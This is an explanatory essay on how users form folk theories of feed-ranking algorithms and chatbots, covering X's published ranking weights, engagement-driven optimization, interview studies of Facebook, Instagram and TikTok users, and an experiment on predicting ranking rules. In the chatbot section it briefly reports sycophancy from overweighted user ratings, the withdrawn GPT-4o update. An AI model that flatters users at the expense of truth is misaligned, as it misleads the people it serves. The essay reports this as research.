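# How users' folk theories of opaque AI systems form, how accurate they are, and what user reports can reveal

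## Opaque systems, folk theories and misaligned optimization

A folk theory of an AI system is a lay person's informal causal explanation of how the system works, which guides how they use it. People who scroll a social media feed or talk to a chatbot see little besides the output, so they come up with their own explanations of what produced it. A user may decide that a feed shows more of whatever they pause on, or be sure that the company shows posts with links to fewer people. Researchers in human–computer interaction have collected such explanations since the 2010s, first for feeds and later for chatbots.

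Research on folk theories bears on how these theories form, how accurate they are, and what users' reports can reveal about the system itself. The reports will matter most to anyone who has to oversee a feed or a chatbot. A complaint may be an early sign that the system is optimizing for the wrong thing, or it may reflect only how the user imagines the system. Telling the two apart requires a rough knowledge of what these systems do.

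### How a feed ranks posts

A feed is the list of posts or videos that a platform assembles when a user opens it. The ranking algorithm is the program that scores candidate posts or videos and decides which the user sees first. X, formerly Twitter, is unusually well documented because the company has published much of its code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces a post through the version released in September 2025. The program first gathers some 1,700 candidates, partly from accounts the user follows and partly from accounts the user doesn't follow, and then scores each one. Filters before and after the scoring remove posts that are too old, already seen by the user or flagged for safety. Finally, the program mixes the remaining posts with advertisements.

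The scoring is simpler than its reputation. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), argued that the large platforms differ in detail and share a core. For each post, a machine-learning model predicts how likely this particular user is to like it, reply to it, repost it and so on, going by what similar users did with similar posts. Engineers give each kind of action a weight. The program multiplies each probability by its weight and adds up the products:

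score = Σ wᵢpᵢ

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability of action i, and wᵢ is its weight. In an invented example with only two actions, a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.20 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.03 | 1 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.03 = 0.34 |

B ranks first, although the user is more than twice as likely to like A. The order depends on the weights as much as on the user. If a reply were worth 3, the posts would tie at 0.13, and if it were worth less, A would rank first.

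A ratio of 1 to 10 is realistic. X published its working weights on 13 August 2026, and Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for sharing a post by copying its link. Unwelcome reactions have negative weights, such as −43.2 for tapping "not interested" and −234 for reporting the post. The weights multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of what people have done. Some readers missed this and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's developers added a note the next day explaining the mistake. On average, a report is more than a thousand times less probable than a like. For a viewer with a 10% chance of liking a post and a 0.01% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.05 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.02. The program then makes further adjustments, such as multiplying the scores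 of strangers' posts by 0.75.

### Engagement, stated preference and misaligned optimization

The actions in the formula are forms of engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time. Platforms have larger aims, like revenue and loyal users, but Narayanan points out that there is no good way to measure how one post at one moment affects those aims. Clicks and replies can be measured immediately, so engineers use them as a stand-in. There is also a commercial reason, according to another Knight First Amendment Institute essay: companies tune their feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these represent attention they can sell to advertisers.

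A stated preference is what a user says they want when asked, as opposed to what their clicks suggest. Suppose the user in the example would say they prefer A. B might be a provocation they cannot resist answering. The formula has no term for stated preferences, so B still ranks first. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a study of Twitter from before its renaming in 2023, found a similar gap in practice, as users did not prefer the political tweets that the engagement-based algorithm selected.

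Optimization is misaligned when a system gets better at a measured target while serving its users' considered interests worse. The term describes a direction over time, so one badly ordered pair of posts is not enough to qualify. A feed would qualify if each new version drew more replies but left people less content with what they had read. Narayanan recounts that before 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how likely people were to click on them, and clickbait thumbnails became ubiquitous until the company switched to expected viewing time. Facebook faced the same conflict in early 2021, when it wanted to lower the ranking of posts that users considered "bad for the world", which it identified with a model trained on survey answers. The first version suppressed objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, and Facebook deployed a weaker one.

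People's considered interests can differ from their stated preferences. People give survey answers that they would take back on reflection, and some ask for worthy material that they then don't use. A survey answer is often better evidence of someone's interests than a click, but it is not conclusive.

An unwelcome post may come from a wrong prediction, pᵢ, rather than from misaligned optimization. Predictions about individuals are poor. Narayanan put the chance that a user engages with a recommended post at under 1% on most platforms in 2023. A better model would fix wrong predictions, but when the fault lies in the weights, it makes things worse because it more reliably finds posts that provoke replies.

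### How reward shapes a chatbot

Chatbot developers also optimize for a measured target, although a chatbot has no posts to rank. They first train a language model to predict text and then to imitate good answers to sample requests. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, each answer gets a numerical score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward usually combines several signals. Automatic checks can establish whether code runs or a sum is correct. Most conversation can't be checked this way, so developers train a second model to imitate the judgments of people who have compared pairs of answers, or they have another AI system grade answers against written principles. Some signals can come from users themselves, through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside a reply. Because a bad answer can still please someone,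 giving these ratings too much weight can produce sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to please or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. This risk became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days. A feed applies its formula every time someone opens the app, but a chatbot's reward is used during training, so users see only the behavior that training produced.

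### What users cannot see

Users of social media feeds and chatbots lack the same sort of information, starting with what the inputs are. Anyone on X can guess that their likes affect the ranking, but fewer would guess the other inputs that X mentions in its description of its code, which include the user's IP address and a history of the posts already served. A chatbot's reply may depend on instructions that the company places ahead of the conversation, or on notes stored from earlier conversations.

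The weights and the objective are even harder to find out. Bekavac and Mayer counted 30 ranking weights in X's 2025 code, all set to zero by default, and the release did not include the values used in production. An outsider could see which reactions the system predicted, but not which ones X had chosen to encourage. The companies behind the large commercial chatbots describe their reward signals in outline at most.

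Companies also run A/B tests, in which they give a changed version to a random group of users and compare their behaviour with that of a control group. X's settings can differ between these groups, so two friends who compare their feeds may be describing two different systems without knowing it. Chatbot companies test new versions on some of their users in the same way.

Even a correct theory can go out of date. In 2018 Facebook counted a reshare 30 times as much as a like, and in 2020 it cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5. X announced a change in July 2026 that favours replies from people the reader already follows (Moon, 2026, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*). Peter Mick, a user who reviews X's code releases with the help of an AI model, counted four changes to the "not interested" weight over the following autumn. His *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*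 lists that weight as −55.72 and the weight of a like as 0.708, up from 0.5 in August.

Mick could do this only because X had opened up so much of its system in August 2026. Along with the code, X introduced a tool that gives users a file on how the ranking system has affected their posts and account, as Pensler described in *Auf GitHub*. Even so, a published weight is of little use without the probability it multiplies, which a neural network computes afresh for each viewer. Mick also found that one switch was missing from the public code, and could not confirm whether a new penalty for posts that fish for replies was already in force.

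### Folk theories and mental models

A common definition of a folk theory comes from French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, whose three surveys on Facebook and Twitter each had more than 1,500 respondents. Alvarado, Heuer and colleagues (2020), in *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube*, quote it as an "intuitive, causal explanation" of a system that shapes what a person believes about the system and how they use it. Because the explanation has to be causal, "short videos do well" is only an observation. It becomes a folk theory when someone adds that they do well because the app counts how many people watch to the end, and starts cutting their own videos to fifteen seconds.

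A mental model is a person's internal representation of a system, used to predict what it will do. It can leave out most of the system's inner workings, but it must let the person work out how the system would respond to a given action. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refrigerator, whose controls people can master without knowing the thermodynamics. People revise their models through use until they get a workable result.

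Mental models and folk theories overlap, but folk theories are broader. They can include beliefs about the motives of the people who built the system, such as that the platform's goals conflict with the user's. They can also be too vague to yield any prediction. As a result, researchers who study mental models tend to measure how well people predict a system, whereas those who collect folk theories have mostly asked what people believe and left open whether it is true. Alvarado and colleagues avoided the term "mental model" partly because YouTube had published too little information for anyone to check a user's model against.

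Accuracy can therefore mean correctly predicting the system's output (predictive accuracy) or correctly describing its mechanism. Suppose the user in the invented example believes that the company promotes quarrels on purpose. The theory has good predictive accuracy, because posts that start arguments do rise. But it may be quite wrong about the mechanism, because the engineers put a weight on replies and may never have thought about quarrels.

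### Symptom and attributed cause

Companies and researchers usually encounter folk theories in user reports, such as complaints, survey answers or posts about what an app has started doing. These reports often include a symptom, which is what the user says the system did, and an attributed cause, which is the user's explanation of why.

Users can be right about what happened and wrong about why, or the reverse. Alvarado and colleagues recount a 2015 study by Motahhare Eslami and colleagues in which Facebook users learned that their feed had left out posts by close friends and family. Some had believed that these friends were deliberately hiding the posts from them. They were right that they hadn't been shown the posts but wrong to blame their friends.

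Often nobody can determine the cause from what the user can see. A person whose posts suddenly lose most of their viewers may write that X has "shadowbanned" them, meaning it has quietly limited their reach. Their view counts will confirm the drop, but reach varies so much from post to post, as Narayanan notes, that users can mistake an ordinary slump for a ban. But Antipov describes filters in X's code that leave some posts visible to a user's followers and keep them out of strangers' recommendations, and to the user this would look much the same as an ordinary slump.

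Reported symptoms also need checking, because people remember the posts that annoyed them better than the ones they scrolled past, and each person sees only one feed. A user who writes "my feed is all arguments now, they want us angry" has reported a symptom that a high weight on replies could produce. Counting the posts in the feed could establish whether it has changed, but scrolling through it won't show what the company wants.

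## What users believe about feeds and how they come to believe it

### Knowing that a feed is ranked

People can't form a theory of how a feed selects posts until they realize that it leaves some out, and in 2015 many Facebook users hadn't realized this. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues, in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, recruited 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois, using quotas to match the US population roughly by gender, age, ethnicity and income. All but one used Facebook every day. The researchers asked participants to imagine that a friend had posted something all her friends could see, and to say whether it would appear in their own feed. Twenty-five (62.5%) thought it certainly would, because they believed that Facebook showed them everything their friends posted.

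These 25 people knew that they sometimes missed posts. They blamed their own habits, such as scrolling too fast or not visiting often enough, and assumed that those posts were still in the feed.

To show participants what Facebook left out, the researchers built FeedVis, which collected up to a week of posts from all of a participant's friends. One column showed every post, and a second showed only those Facebook had put in the participant's feed. Hidden posts had a white background and the rest a blue one. Another screen sorted friends by how many of their posts had appeared in the feed, from almost none to almost all.

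Eleven of the previously unaware participants discovered they had been wrong about particular friends. Seven had thought these friends never posted. A few had thought the friends had left Facebook, including one who knew about a friend's family troubles and assumed the friend had closed her account. Their explanations were causal and fitted what they had seen, but didn't involve an algorithm.

FeedVis also let participants say what they would change. On average they moved 43% of their friends into a different group, but only 17% of a sample of posts between "shown" and "hidden". Many were angry at first, yet 21 of the 40 came to appreciate the filter, often after seeing how many of the hidden items were birthday wishes between friends. A person may object to how a feed treats their brother and still agree with most of its choices of posts, so a survey could find either disapproval or approval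 depending on whether it asked about people or posts.

The other 15 participants already knew about the filter, and most had worked it out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that they saw some friends far more than others, and seven had reasoned that nobody could read everything that hundreds of friends posted. Only three had learned of it from other people or the news. The aware group opened Facebook 27 times a day on average, against seven times for the unaware group. It also included all seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group, where Facebook displayed how many people each post had reached. Years of membership and number of friends made no detectable difference. Eslami and colleagues concluded that people learn about an algorithm by engaging with it actively, for example by posting or changing settings. Awareness could also lead to engagement, since someone who already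 suspects a filter has a reason to look for the settings.

Later surveys mostly asked whether people understood the ranking. In a Pew Research Center survey reported by Fortune (2018), 53% of adult Facebook users in the US said they did not understand well why their feed included some posts and not others, while 14% said they understood it very well. According to Facebook's *How Does News Feed Predict What You Want to See?* (2021), most people by then knew that an algorithm was involved but still misunderstood a lot about it.

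Awareness is still incomplete. In a 2025 survey of 3,351 people in Belgium, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Spain by the consumer group Euroconsumers, 42% said they did not notice algorithms shaping their feeds, according to a summary by the Lisbon Council, a think tank. This is lower than 62.5%, but the figures aren't comparable, because someone can know that TikTok ranks videos and not notice it while scrolling. Decision Marketing's *Social media fans direct algorithms to a different beat* reports a figure from the consultancy MTM that suggests much greater awareness, with 94% of regular social media users having done something to manage what algorithmic feeds show them. That number depends heavily on who counts as a regular user and what counts as doing something.

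Many of the 2,000 respondents in *Forced Feed 2026* (2026), a report by the campaign group Cybersmile, felt unaware of how algorithms determine what they see. But people's ratings of their own understanding are a poor guide to what they know. *Confident kids, cautious elders* (Chung, 2026) reports that young people are more confident than their elders about understanding algorithms, but not more knowledgeable.

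### What the theories contain

People who know that an algorithm exists still have to guess how it works. The FeedVis participants thought aloud as they compared the two columns. *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016), a separate paper, distinguishes ten folk theories among their guesses. Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious, users are developing “folk theories”* lists the theories with examples.

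| Theory | What its holders believed |
|---|---|
| Personal engagement | The more you interact with someone, the more of their posts you see. |
| Global popularity | Posts with more likes and comments reach more people. |
| Format | Plain text reaches more people than a post with a photo or video. |
| Narcissus | You see more from people who resemble you, such as members of the same rugby group. |
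| Original content | A photo you upload yourself travels further than one you reshare. |
| Control panel | Your settings, and the posts you have hidden, shape what appears. |
| Loud and quiet friends | Friends who post constantly can bury everyone else. |
| Eye of Providence | Facebook sees everything, including your politics, and nobody can know how. |
| Fresh blood | New friends get extra prominence. |
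| Randomness | Facebook shows an arbitrary share of each friend's posts. |

The researchers then asked participants how they would accomplish tasks such as getting a cousin's story to appear in the feed. Participants used only two of the ten theories, personal engagement and control panel, although the others helped them make sense of their feeds. Eight people couldn't think of anything to try. One woman said she would gladly follow Facebook's instructions if it gave her any.

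The paper takes its title from a participant who liked friends' posts and then hid them, pleased about the news but not wanting to hear about it all the time. A ranking formula that treats every like as a request for more such posts would be wrong about this user.

The paper also examined the effect of "seams", its term for visible hints in an interface about what the automation is doing. Participants who saw the many seams in FeedVis could develop theories quickly, and they made plans that depended on those theories. The theories weren't necessarily right. FeedVis showed whose posts had got through but not why, so participants supplied their own explanations. One participant formed the "fresh blood" theory from a single case, explaining a friend's prominence by how recently the two had become friends.

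Platforms such as Instagram and LinkedIn have started adding notes to certain posts to explain why they recommended them. *Exploring social media users' experiences with algorithmic transparency cues* (Oeldorf-Hirsch, Romann et al., 2025) surveyed 515 adult social media users in the US about these notes. A note has room for a reason or two, whereas X's code has 30 ranking weights. Someone who generalizes from the notes will probably overrate the few factors they mention.

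French and Hancock studied people's attitudes to the system as a whole. They asked 3,375 people for metaphors that described Facebook's feed or Twitter. They then surveyed a second group of 1,547 and condensed the metaphors using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding items that people tend to answer alike. The same four theories emerged for both platforms: the rational assistant, the unwanted observer, the transparent platform and the corporate black box. A third survey, of 1,597 people, reproduced the result. Someone who sees the system as a rational assistant might take an odd recommendation for an honest mistake, while someone who sees it as an unwanted observer might take it as proof of being watched.

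*Folk theories of algorithms* (Ytre-Arne and Moe, 2020) identifies five theories in written answers to a representative 2019 survey in Norway. People saw algorithms as confining (they narrow what people see), practical (they save effort), reductive (they turn people into crude categories), intangible (they are hard to grasp) and exploitative (they use people for profit). The prevailing emotion was irritation. Ytre-Arne and Moe contrast this with the resignation other scholars had described, and think irritation could eventually inspire political action.

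Prenga and Horneber (2025), in *User Folk Theories of Instagram's Algorithm*, interviewed 20 Instagram users and found versions of all five theories, plus three more. Some users considered the algorithm controllable, meaning they could influence or manage it. Some thought a feed represents its owner, so a friend's recommendations reveal something about the friend. And some considered the algorithm influential, meaning it shapes opinions and behaviour. Prenga and Horneber attribute the additions to Instagram's high degree of personalization. Their use of interviews may also have contributed, because people can say more in an interview than in a survey text box.

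Researchers could test the belief that photos reduce a post's reach, and Popowski and colleagues have since tested how well people predict 25 ranking algorithms. The belief that algorithms are exploitative is too broad to test this way, but it may well determine whom users blame when they see an unwelcome post. Interviews with 20 or 40 people can't show how common each theory is.

### How a theory takes shape

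A theory typically starts when a feed does something unexpected. The user thinks of a possible cause, tests it, discusses it with other people and adjusts the theory. Not everyone goes through all of these steps, and some people repeat them several times.

Much of the detail comes from two studies. *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with 28 people aged 19 to 25 at or near a university in the American Midwest. The interviewer noted anything a participant mentioned that might affect who saw their posts, and the participant later arranged cards naming these factors to show how the platform worked. *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms* (DeVito, 2021) follows 25 LGBTQ+ users through seven weeks of exercises in the summer of 2019, in which they kept journals, drew diagrams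 and listed changes they had noticed. DeVito chose this group because a post that reaches the wrong relative can harm them, which gives them more reason than most people to think about how posts spread.

One of the 25 was getting far fewer reactions and comments than five years earlier, and wrote that the algorithm must have changed, or perhaps friends were using Facebook less. Either would produce the same drop. People also confuse different kinds of change. When DeVito asked specifically about changes to the algorithm, slightly under half of the answers described new features or layouts. She suspects that visible redesigns draw attention away from changes nobody can see. A user could easily blame a new layout for a shift in the feed that a new ranking weight caused. DeVito counted every change that participants perceived, whether or not it had happened, so her study can't show how often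 they were right.

When people try to explain why their feed shows them something, they often settle on something they remember doing. Vera and Ghosh (2025), in *They've Over-Emphasized That One Search*, interviewed 14 current and former TikTok users between December 2022 and February 2023 about videos they could not get rid of. Several blamed a single search. One man had lent his phone to a friend, who looked up a health problem, and videos about antibiotics had been appearing ever since. Another participant described five weeks of videos on a subject after searching for it once. Others suspected videos that had looped while the phone lay unattended, the tastes of people they followed, or a general push for popular videos. People can recall a deliberate search weeks later, but hardly anyone remembers lingering for a few seconds on each of 40 videos, so they may blame the search for recommendations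 that came from the lingering.

People also look for clues in the app itself. One participant in the 2018 study inferred that Facebook took a post's content into account because it had a button for seeing less of that kind of content. Another thought that Instagram favoured celebrities because they brought it money. An exchange student from Singapore used evidence more carefully. The student reasoned that if location mattered, posts from friends in the United States should now rank above posts from friends back home, but they didn't. However, the student may have been closer to the friends in Singapore and liked more of their posts, which could have hidden an effect of location.

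Many users test their theories, usually on a small scale. Several of DeVito's participants would wait and watch after a change, or spend an hour at most trying things out. In the most ambitious test, a participant recruited nine friends, and together they picked five other friends, five pages and five groups that they had in common. Three of the ten reacted to posts from these sources only with a "like", three only with a "love", three as they normally would and one not at all. They charted how often the sources came up in their feeds and concluded that "love" made a source appear more often. This was a much better test than most people manage because the group compared different reactions over the same period. But with three people to a reaction, the difference could have come from whatever else those three were doing on Facebook.

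The TikTok users had less success. Nine of the 14 tried to get rid of unwanted videos by swiping past them quickly, and smaller numbers blocked accounts or tapped "not interested". One participant filtered out "wedding", "bride" and related words. The filter worked as described, but wedding videos kept arriving under other hashtags. Blocking a creator did little because the next video of the same kind came from someone else. One woman deleted the app. Vera and Ghosh use the term "algorithmic persistence" for the user's perception that a feed keeps delivering unwanted content despite considerable effort to stop it.

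The study shows convincingly how a control can fail: a word filter can miss videos on a topic if they don't contain the filtered words. Its evidence on how often this happens is much weaker. Vera and Ghosh recruited people who were already trying to avoid some kind of video, which left out anyone who had solved the problem and forgotten about it. They also relied on what participants told them, without logging any feeds, and suggest that others use automated accounts to check. Users also can't easily tell why an attempt failed. If fast swiping doesn't work, TikTok may be ignoring it, or may be counting it but giving more weight to something else.

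Success can be just as misleading. In the 2018 study, a student who had recently come from India got little response to photos on Instagram, started adding hashtags and got more. From then on, the student believed that hashtags were the main factor in a post's reach. The theory worked well enough that the student had no reason to question it. Quartz mentions a 1986 study of home heating by Willett Kempton, who found that some people treat a thermostat like a tap and expect more heat to flow when they turn it up further. They are wrong about the mechanism, but in some cases they use less energy than people who understand it.

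Users also learn about feeds from other people. In the 2018 study, 89% of participants drew on what they had seen on the platform itself, and half combined this with outside information, mainly from friends and the media. Those who relied only on their own observation had above-average internet skills, and those who relied only on outside advice had below-average skills. Friends can correct a mistake quickly. One participant learned how widely Facebook displayed tagged posts only when an annoyed friend phoned to complain. But friends' agreement is less useful as confirmation, because it may not be independent. Another participant had long suspected that likes and comments affected the feed, and became sure of it when her boyfriend, who had read it on Reddit, said so.

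People who earn money from a platform have more reason to compare notes. DeVito cites research on Instagram influencers who work together to identify changes to the feed, Etsy sellers who do much the same for search results, and Airbnb hosts who study forums and official documentation. The media scholar Sophie Bishop named such talk among creators "algorithmic gossip". Creators who pool their experience can notice patterns they couldn't see from a single account. But the sample they hear is biased, because creators whose views doubled after a change have more reason to talk about it than those whose views stayed the same. Ordinary users also tell stories about the algorithm. In *Theorizing stories about algorithms*, an ethnographic study of TikTok, Schellewald (2022) argues that these stories bring the invisible algorithm back to people's attention and so sustain shared beliefs about it.

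How people revise a theory depends partly on how much is in it. DeVito sorted her participants' theories into four levels.

| Level | What the theory contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Basic awareness | Some automatic system has some effect. | "The app makes certain decisions for you." |
| Causal powers | The system has a specific effect. | "It picks what I see." |
| Mechanistic fragments | Several factors matter. | "It looks at likes, the time of posting and how close we are." |
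| Mechanistic ordering | The factors work in a particular order or have different weights. | "It first keeps only close friends, then ranks their posts mostly by how often I comment." |

After a change, people at the first two levels tended to adjust their posts or privacy settings slightly and hope that it helped. They had no particular part of their theory to replace. People whose theories included several factors could drop one or give it more weight, and they gathered more information and ran more tests. DeVito sorted the theories by structure and didn't check whether they were true, so even a detailed theory could be wrong at every step.

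Most participants were willing to revise their theories when offered new information. In the card exercise, interviewers gave them cards for factors they hadn't mentioned, such as location and celebrity status, and invited them to rearrange everything. DeVito and colleagues judged 17 of the 28 theories malleable, and one participant tripled the number of factors in theirs. Eight theories were rigid. The people who held them had mostly relied on their own observation, and they rejected the new cards or put them at the bottom. The interviewers stressed that there were no right answers, but some participants may have accepted a card simply because a researcher offered it.

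Revising a theory also takes effort, which people resent. Many of DeVito's participants described keeping up with changes as work, and did it only while they felt the platform still served its purpose. When a change seemed to conflict with that purpose, some posted less or left, and a few resisted. One participant believed that Facebook had begun to show posts only from favoured friends, so she looked up neglected friends and liked many of their old posts. She meant the likes as a protest against the ranking, but they would have looked like any others in Facebook's data.

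### Why a personal test can mislead

Even a careful user can draw the wrong conclusion when two things change at once. In an invented example, a creator posts cooking videos at six in the evening and usually gets about 10,000 views on each. One week she switches to travel videos and posts them at eight in the morning. Her views fall to about 4,000, and she reports that the platform is suppressing her account.

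Her view counts confirm the symptom, but the attributed cause has at least five rivals:

- **Posting time:** Fewer of her followers may be looking at their phones at eight in the morning.
- **Topic:** As the Knight First Amendment Institute essay explains, an algorithmic feed is more likely to recommend a post to people whose interests, judging by their past engagement, resemble the poster's. The program has learned to find her an audience that likes cooking, and this audience may skip travel.
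- **Quality:** She has made many cooking videos and hardly any travel videos, so the new ones may be worse.
- **Chance:** If she had just had an unusually good month, a fall was likely anyway.
- **Changes elsewhere:** The platform may have altered its weights or put her viewers in an A/B test, or a holiday may have begun.

Comparing the week before with the week after can't separate these causes, because she has seen only two of the four combinations of topic and time. To fill in the others, she could make 20 cooking videos and 20 travel videos over eight weeks and draw lots for the posting times, so that each combination gets ten videos. She should compare medians, since a single hit with 100,000 views could raise the average of ten ordinary videos by about 9,000. Suppose that the median views come out like this:

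| | 6 p.m. | 8 a.m. |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 9,500 | 9,000 |
| Travel | 4,500 | 4,000 |

Travel videos get 5,000 fewer views than cooking videos at either hour, and morning posts get 500 fewer than evening posts on either topic. The switch to travel therefore explains nearly all of the drop in views, though the test doesn't show whether her viewers dislike the subject or her way of filming it. Her evening cooking videos get almost as many views as they used to, which is evidence against a restriction on the whole account.

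If all four numbers had been low, her suspicion would have been harder to dismiss. But a change to the ranking could also lower all four. To tell the difference, she would need figures for the same weeks from similar creators who had not changed anything. If their views had fallen as much as hers, the cause would probably be something that affected them all. If only hers had fallen, a restriction on her account would be more plausible, but so would other causes specific to her account, such as followers losing interest.

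The exercise couldn't rule out a restriction that applied only to her travel videos, because that would produce the same table as an audience that didn't care for travel. Checking whether she had lost views mainly among strangers or among followers wouldn't distinguish the two, since a feed that had learned to show her work to cooking enthusiasts would also recommend her travel videos to fewer strangers. She would need the platform to tell her whether it had restricted them.

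## How well people can predict a ranking algorithm

### Three kinds of accuracy

A folk theory can be right or wrong about a feed's output, its mechanism, or the operator's motive, and each kind of claim takes different evidence to check. Anyone with a set of posts and the app's ranking of them could check whether arguments rise to the top. Checking whether they rise because replies count heavily would take the actual weights, or an experiment that changed only the number of replies. Checking whether the company wanted people to argue would take internal documents or testimony from the people who made the decision.

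Interview studies seldom test whether users' theories are accurate. Most aim only to learn what users believe, and researchers usually couldn't check those beliefs anyway, because nobody outside the company can rerun a participant's personal feed. Some theories, such as the belief that the app shows whatever the company wants people to see, would also fit any possible feed.

*Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024), a study of fans who organize to influence algorithms, describes folk theories as often not entirely accurate because users lack detailed knowledge of the system. This is very likely true, but finding out how many errors users make requires comparing their theories with a known algorithm.

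### An experiment with an answer key

Popowski and colleagues set up 25 ranking algorithms of their own. They recruited 1,250 people in the United States and assigned about 50 to each algorithm, with each person seeing only one. The posts were all political and came from the home feeds of many Twitter/X users. Participants could see each post's text, date and time, and how many likes, replies, retweets and views it had.

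Participants first studied a ranked feed of 12 posts for at least a minute. Six posts came from the top eighth of the ranking and six from the bottom eighth, and a banner between the two groups explained that people would be unlikely ever to see the lower group on a real platform. Participants could add more posts, but nobody told them the ranking rule. They then practised on ten pairs of posts, picking the post in each pair that they thought ranked higher and learning immediately whether they were right.

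The test had 30 pairs of posts, each with one from the top eighth and one from the bottom eighth, and participants got no feedback. They earned ten cents for every correct answer beyond 15, the average score for guessing. Afterwards they described how they thought the algorithm worked, and two researchers scored each description from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the real rule. The study therefore measured how accurate participants were about the output and the mechanism, but not about motive.

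Popowski and colleagues expected people to predict an algorithm well only if it met three conditions. Each algorithm in the last column meets only two of them.

| Condition | Meaning | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | The idea behind the ranking comes readily to mind. | Most likes | Most commas, as a share of all punctuation |
| Compact | People can grasp the ranking as a single idea. | Best writing | Likes minus 20 times retweets, divided by views |
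| Aligned | The program applies the idea as the person would. | Most recent | Most likes, with some posts swapped at random |

"Aligned" here means only that the person and the program agree about, for example, which posts are toxic. It does not refer to AI alignment or to whether a system serves its users' interests. One of the 25 algorithms ranked posts by extreme toxicity and still counted as aligned.

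The conditions also don't depend on how complicated the program is. The toxicity ranking used a machine-learning model that real platforms use for moderation, but people know what a toxic post looks like. Counting commas takes only a few lines of code, but hardly anyone would think of it. People can also differ in what they see as a single idea. For example, a doctor may recognize one disorder where a patient sees unrelated symptoms.

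### What participants got right

Five of the algorithms met all three conditions: the ones that ranked posts by likes, by recency, by toxicity, by writing quality, and by how factual a post's presentation was. Participants who had one of these algorithms chose correctly in 85% of the 30 pairs on average, compared with 54% for the other 20 algorithms and 50% for guessing. Even the hardest of the five was easier to predict (79.6%) than the easiest of the other 20 (61.6%). Meeting only one or two of the conditions made no statistically detectable difference.

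The size of the gap depends partly on which algorithms Popowski and colleagues chose. They decided for themselves which conditions each algorithm met, and they treated each condition as either met or not met, while acknowledging that it can be met to different degrees. In an earlier version of the experiment, people did better than the theory allowed on an algorithm that divided likes by views. The researchers left that algorithm out of the final version, partly because a rule with two features is a borderline case of compactness.

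They also concede that some of the algorithms were contrived. One ranked posts by the proportion of odd digits in their engagement counts. Several others included random swaps, so even a participant who knew the rule would have got some pairs wrong. Because the 54% comes from a deliberately awkward collection of algorithms, it isn't an estimate of how well people predict Instagram's ranking. The 85% may overstate people's ability, because a post from the top eighth is much easier to tell from one in the bottom eighth than from one ranked next to it.

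The written descriptions help explain the low scores. Only 133 participants, about 11%, described the rule completely or nearly so, and all but eight of them had one of the five predictable algorithms. Participants whose descriptions matched completely had little trouble applying the rule, averaging 97.5% on the test, while those whose descriptions were completely wrong averaged 55%.

Participants who didn't find the rule tended to choose something they could see on the screen or already associated with political posts. Among participants whose algorithm ignored engagement, 44% believed that it used engagement. The corresponding figures were 19% for posting time and 17% for partisan leaning. The instructions may have encouraged the two most common mistakes, because they named engagement and posting time as examples of features that could matter. But real apps also show like counts under posts,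 and people have heard for years that feeds rank posts by engagement. A user's claim that engagement drives a feed is therefore weak evidence, since many people would say the same about a feed that ignored it.

About half of the participants (52%) settled on a single feature. More than 50 said they started with one feature and added others when a practice question proved them wrong. One began with posting time, added replies, retweets and likes, and thought political text might matter too. Such lists rarely explained how the features combined, so they were hard to use for prediction and almost impossible to refute. Under this participant's theory, for example, either a newer post with few replies or an older post with many could rank first. DeVito found theories with the same structure among real users and placed them at the level of "mechanistic fragments".

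### Right answers from wrong theories

About 8% of participants got at least 24 of the 30 pairs (80%) right, although their descriptions of the rule matched the real one weakly or not at all. Luck can't explain this, because someone who guessed on every pair would score that high only about once in 1,400 attempts.

This happens because features of posts are correlated. Many participants who had the "most likes" algorithm thought that replies, retweets or views also mattered, but they still predicted well because popular posts tend to have more likes, replies, retweets and views. Suppose that one post has 900 likes and 210 replies, and another has 40 likes and 6 replies. Someone who thinks the algorithm ranks by likes and someone who thinks it ranks by replies will both pick the first. Their predictions would differ only for an unusual post, such as one with 60 likes and 350 mostly angry replies.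 Popowski and colleagues compared rules on pairs of very high- and very low-ranked posts and found that several gave the same answer most of the time.

| Actual rule | Rule that often gave the same answer | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Most likes | Most replies, most retweets or most views | 100% |
| Best writing | Least toxic | 85% |
| Most factual | Least toxic | 77% |
| Most recent | Most right-wing | 72% |

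The 100% is partly due to the easy contrasts. If two posts had similar numbers of likes, the one with more likes would often have fewer replies.

Some of the correlations were accidents of the collection, so rules based on them would probably not work on next month's posts. One participant ranked the post with fewer words higher and scored 87% on an algorithm that combined likes, retweets and views. Two others, whose algorithm counted first-person pronouns, got nearly everything right by ranking posts that were 15, 16 or 17 days old lower.

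Popowski and colleagues tested the explanation in the earlier version of the study. They first simulated the scores people would have got on the likes-divided-by-views algorithm by following the wrong theories they described, and found that those theories could account for the surprisingly good scores. They then ran another experiment with posts selected to remove the correlations, and accuracy fell.

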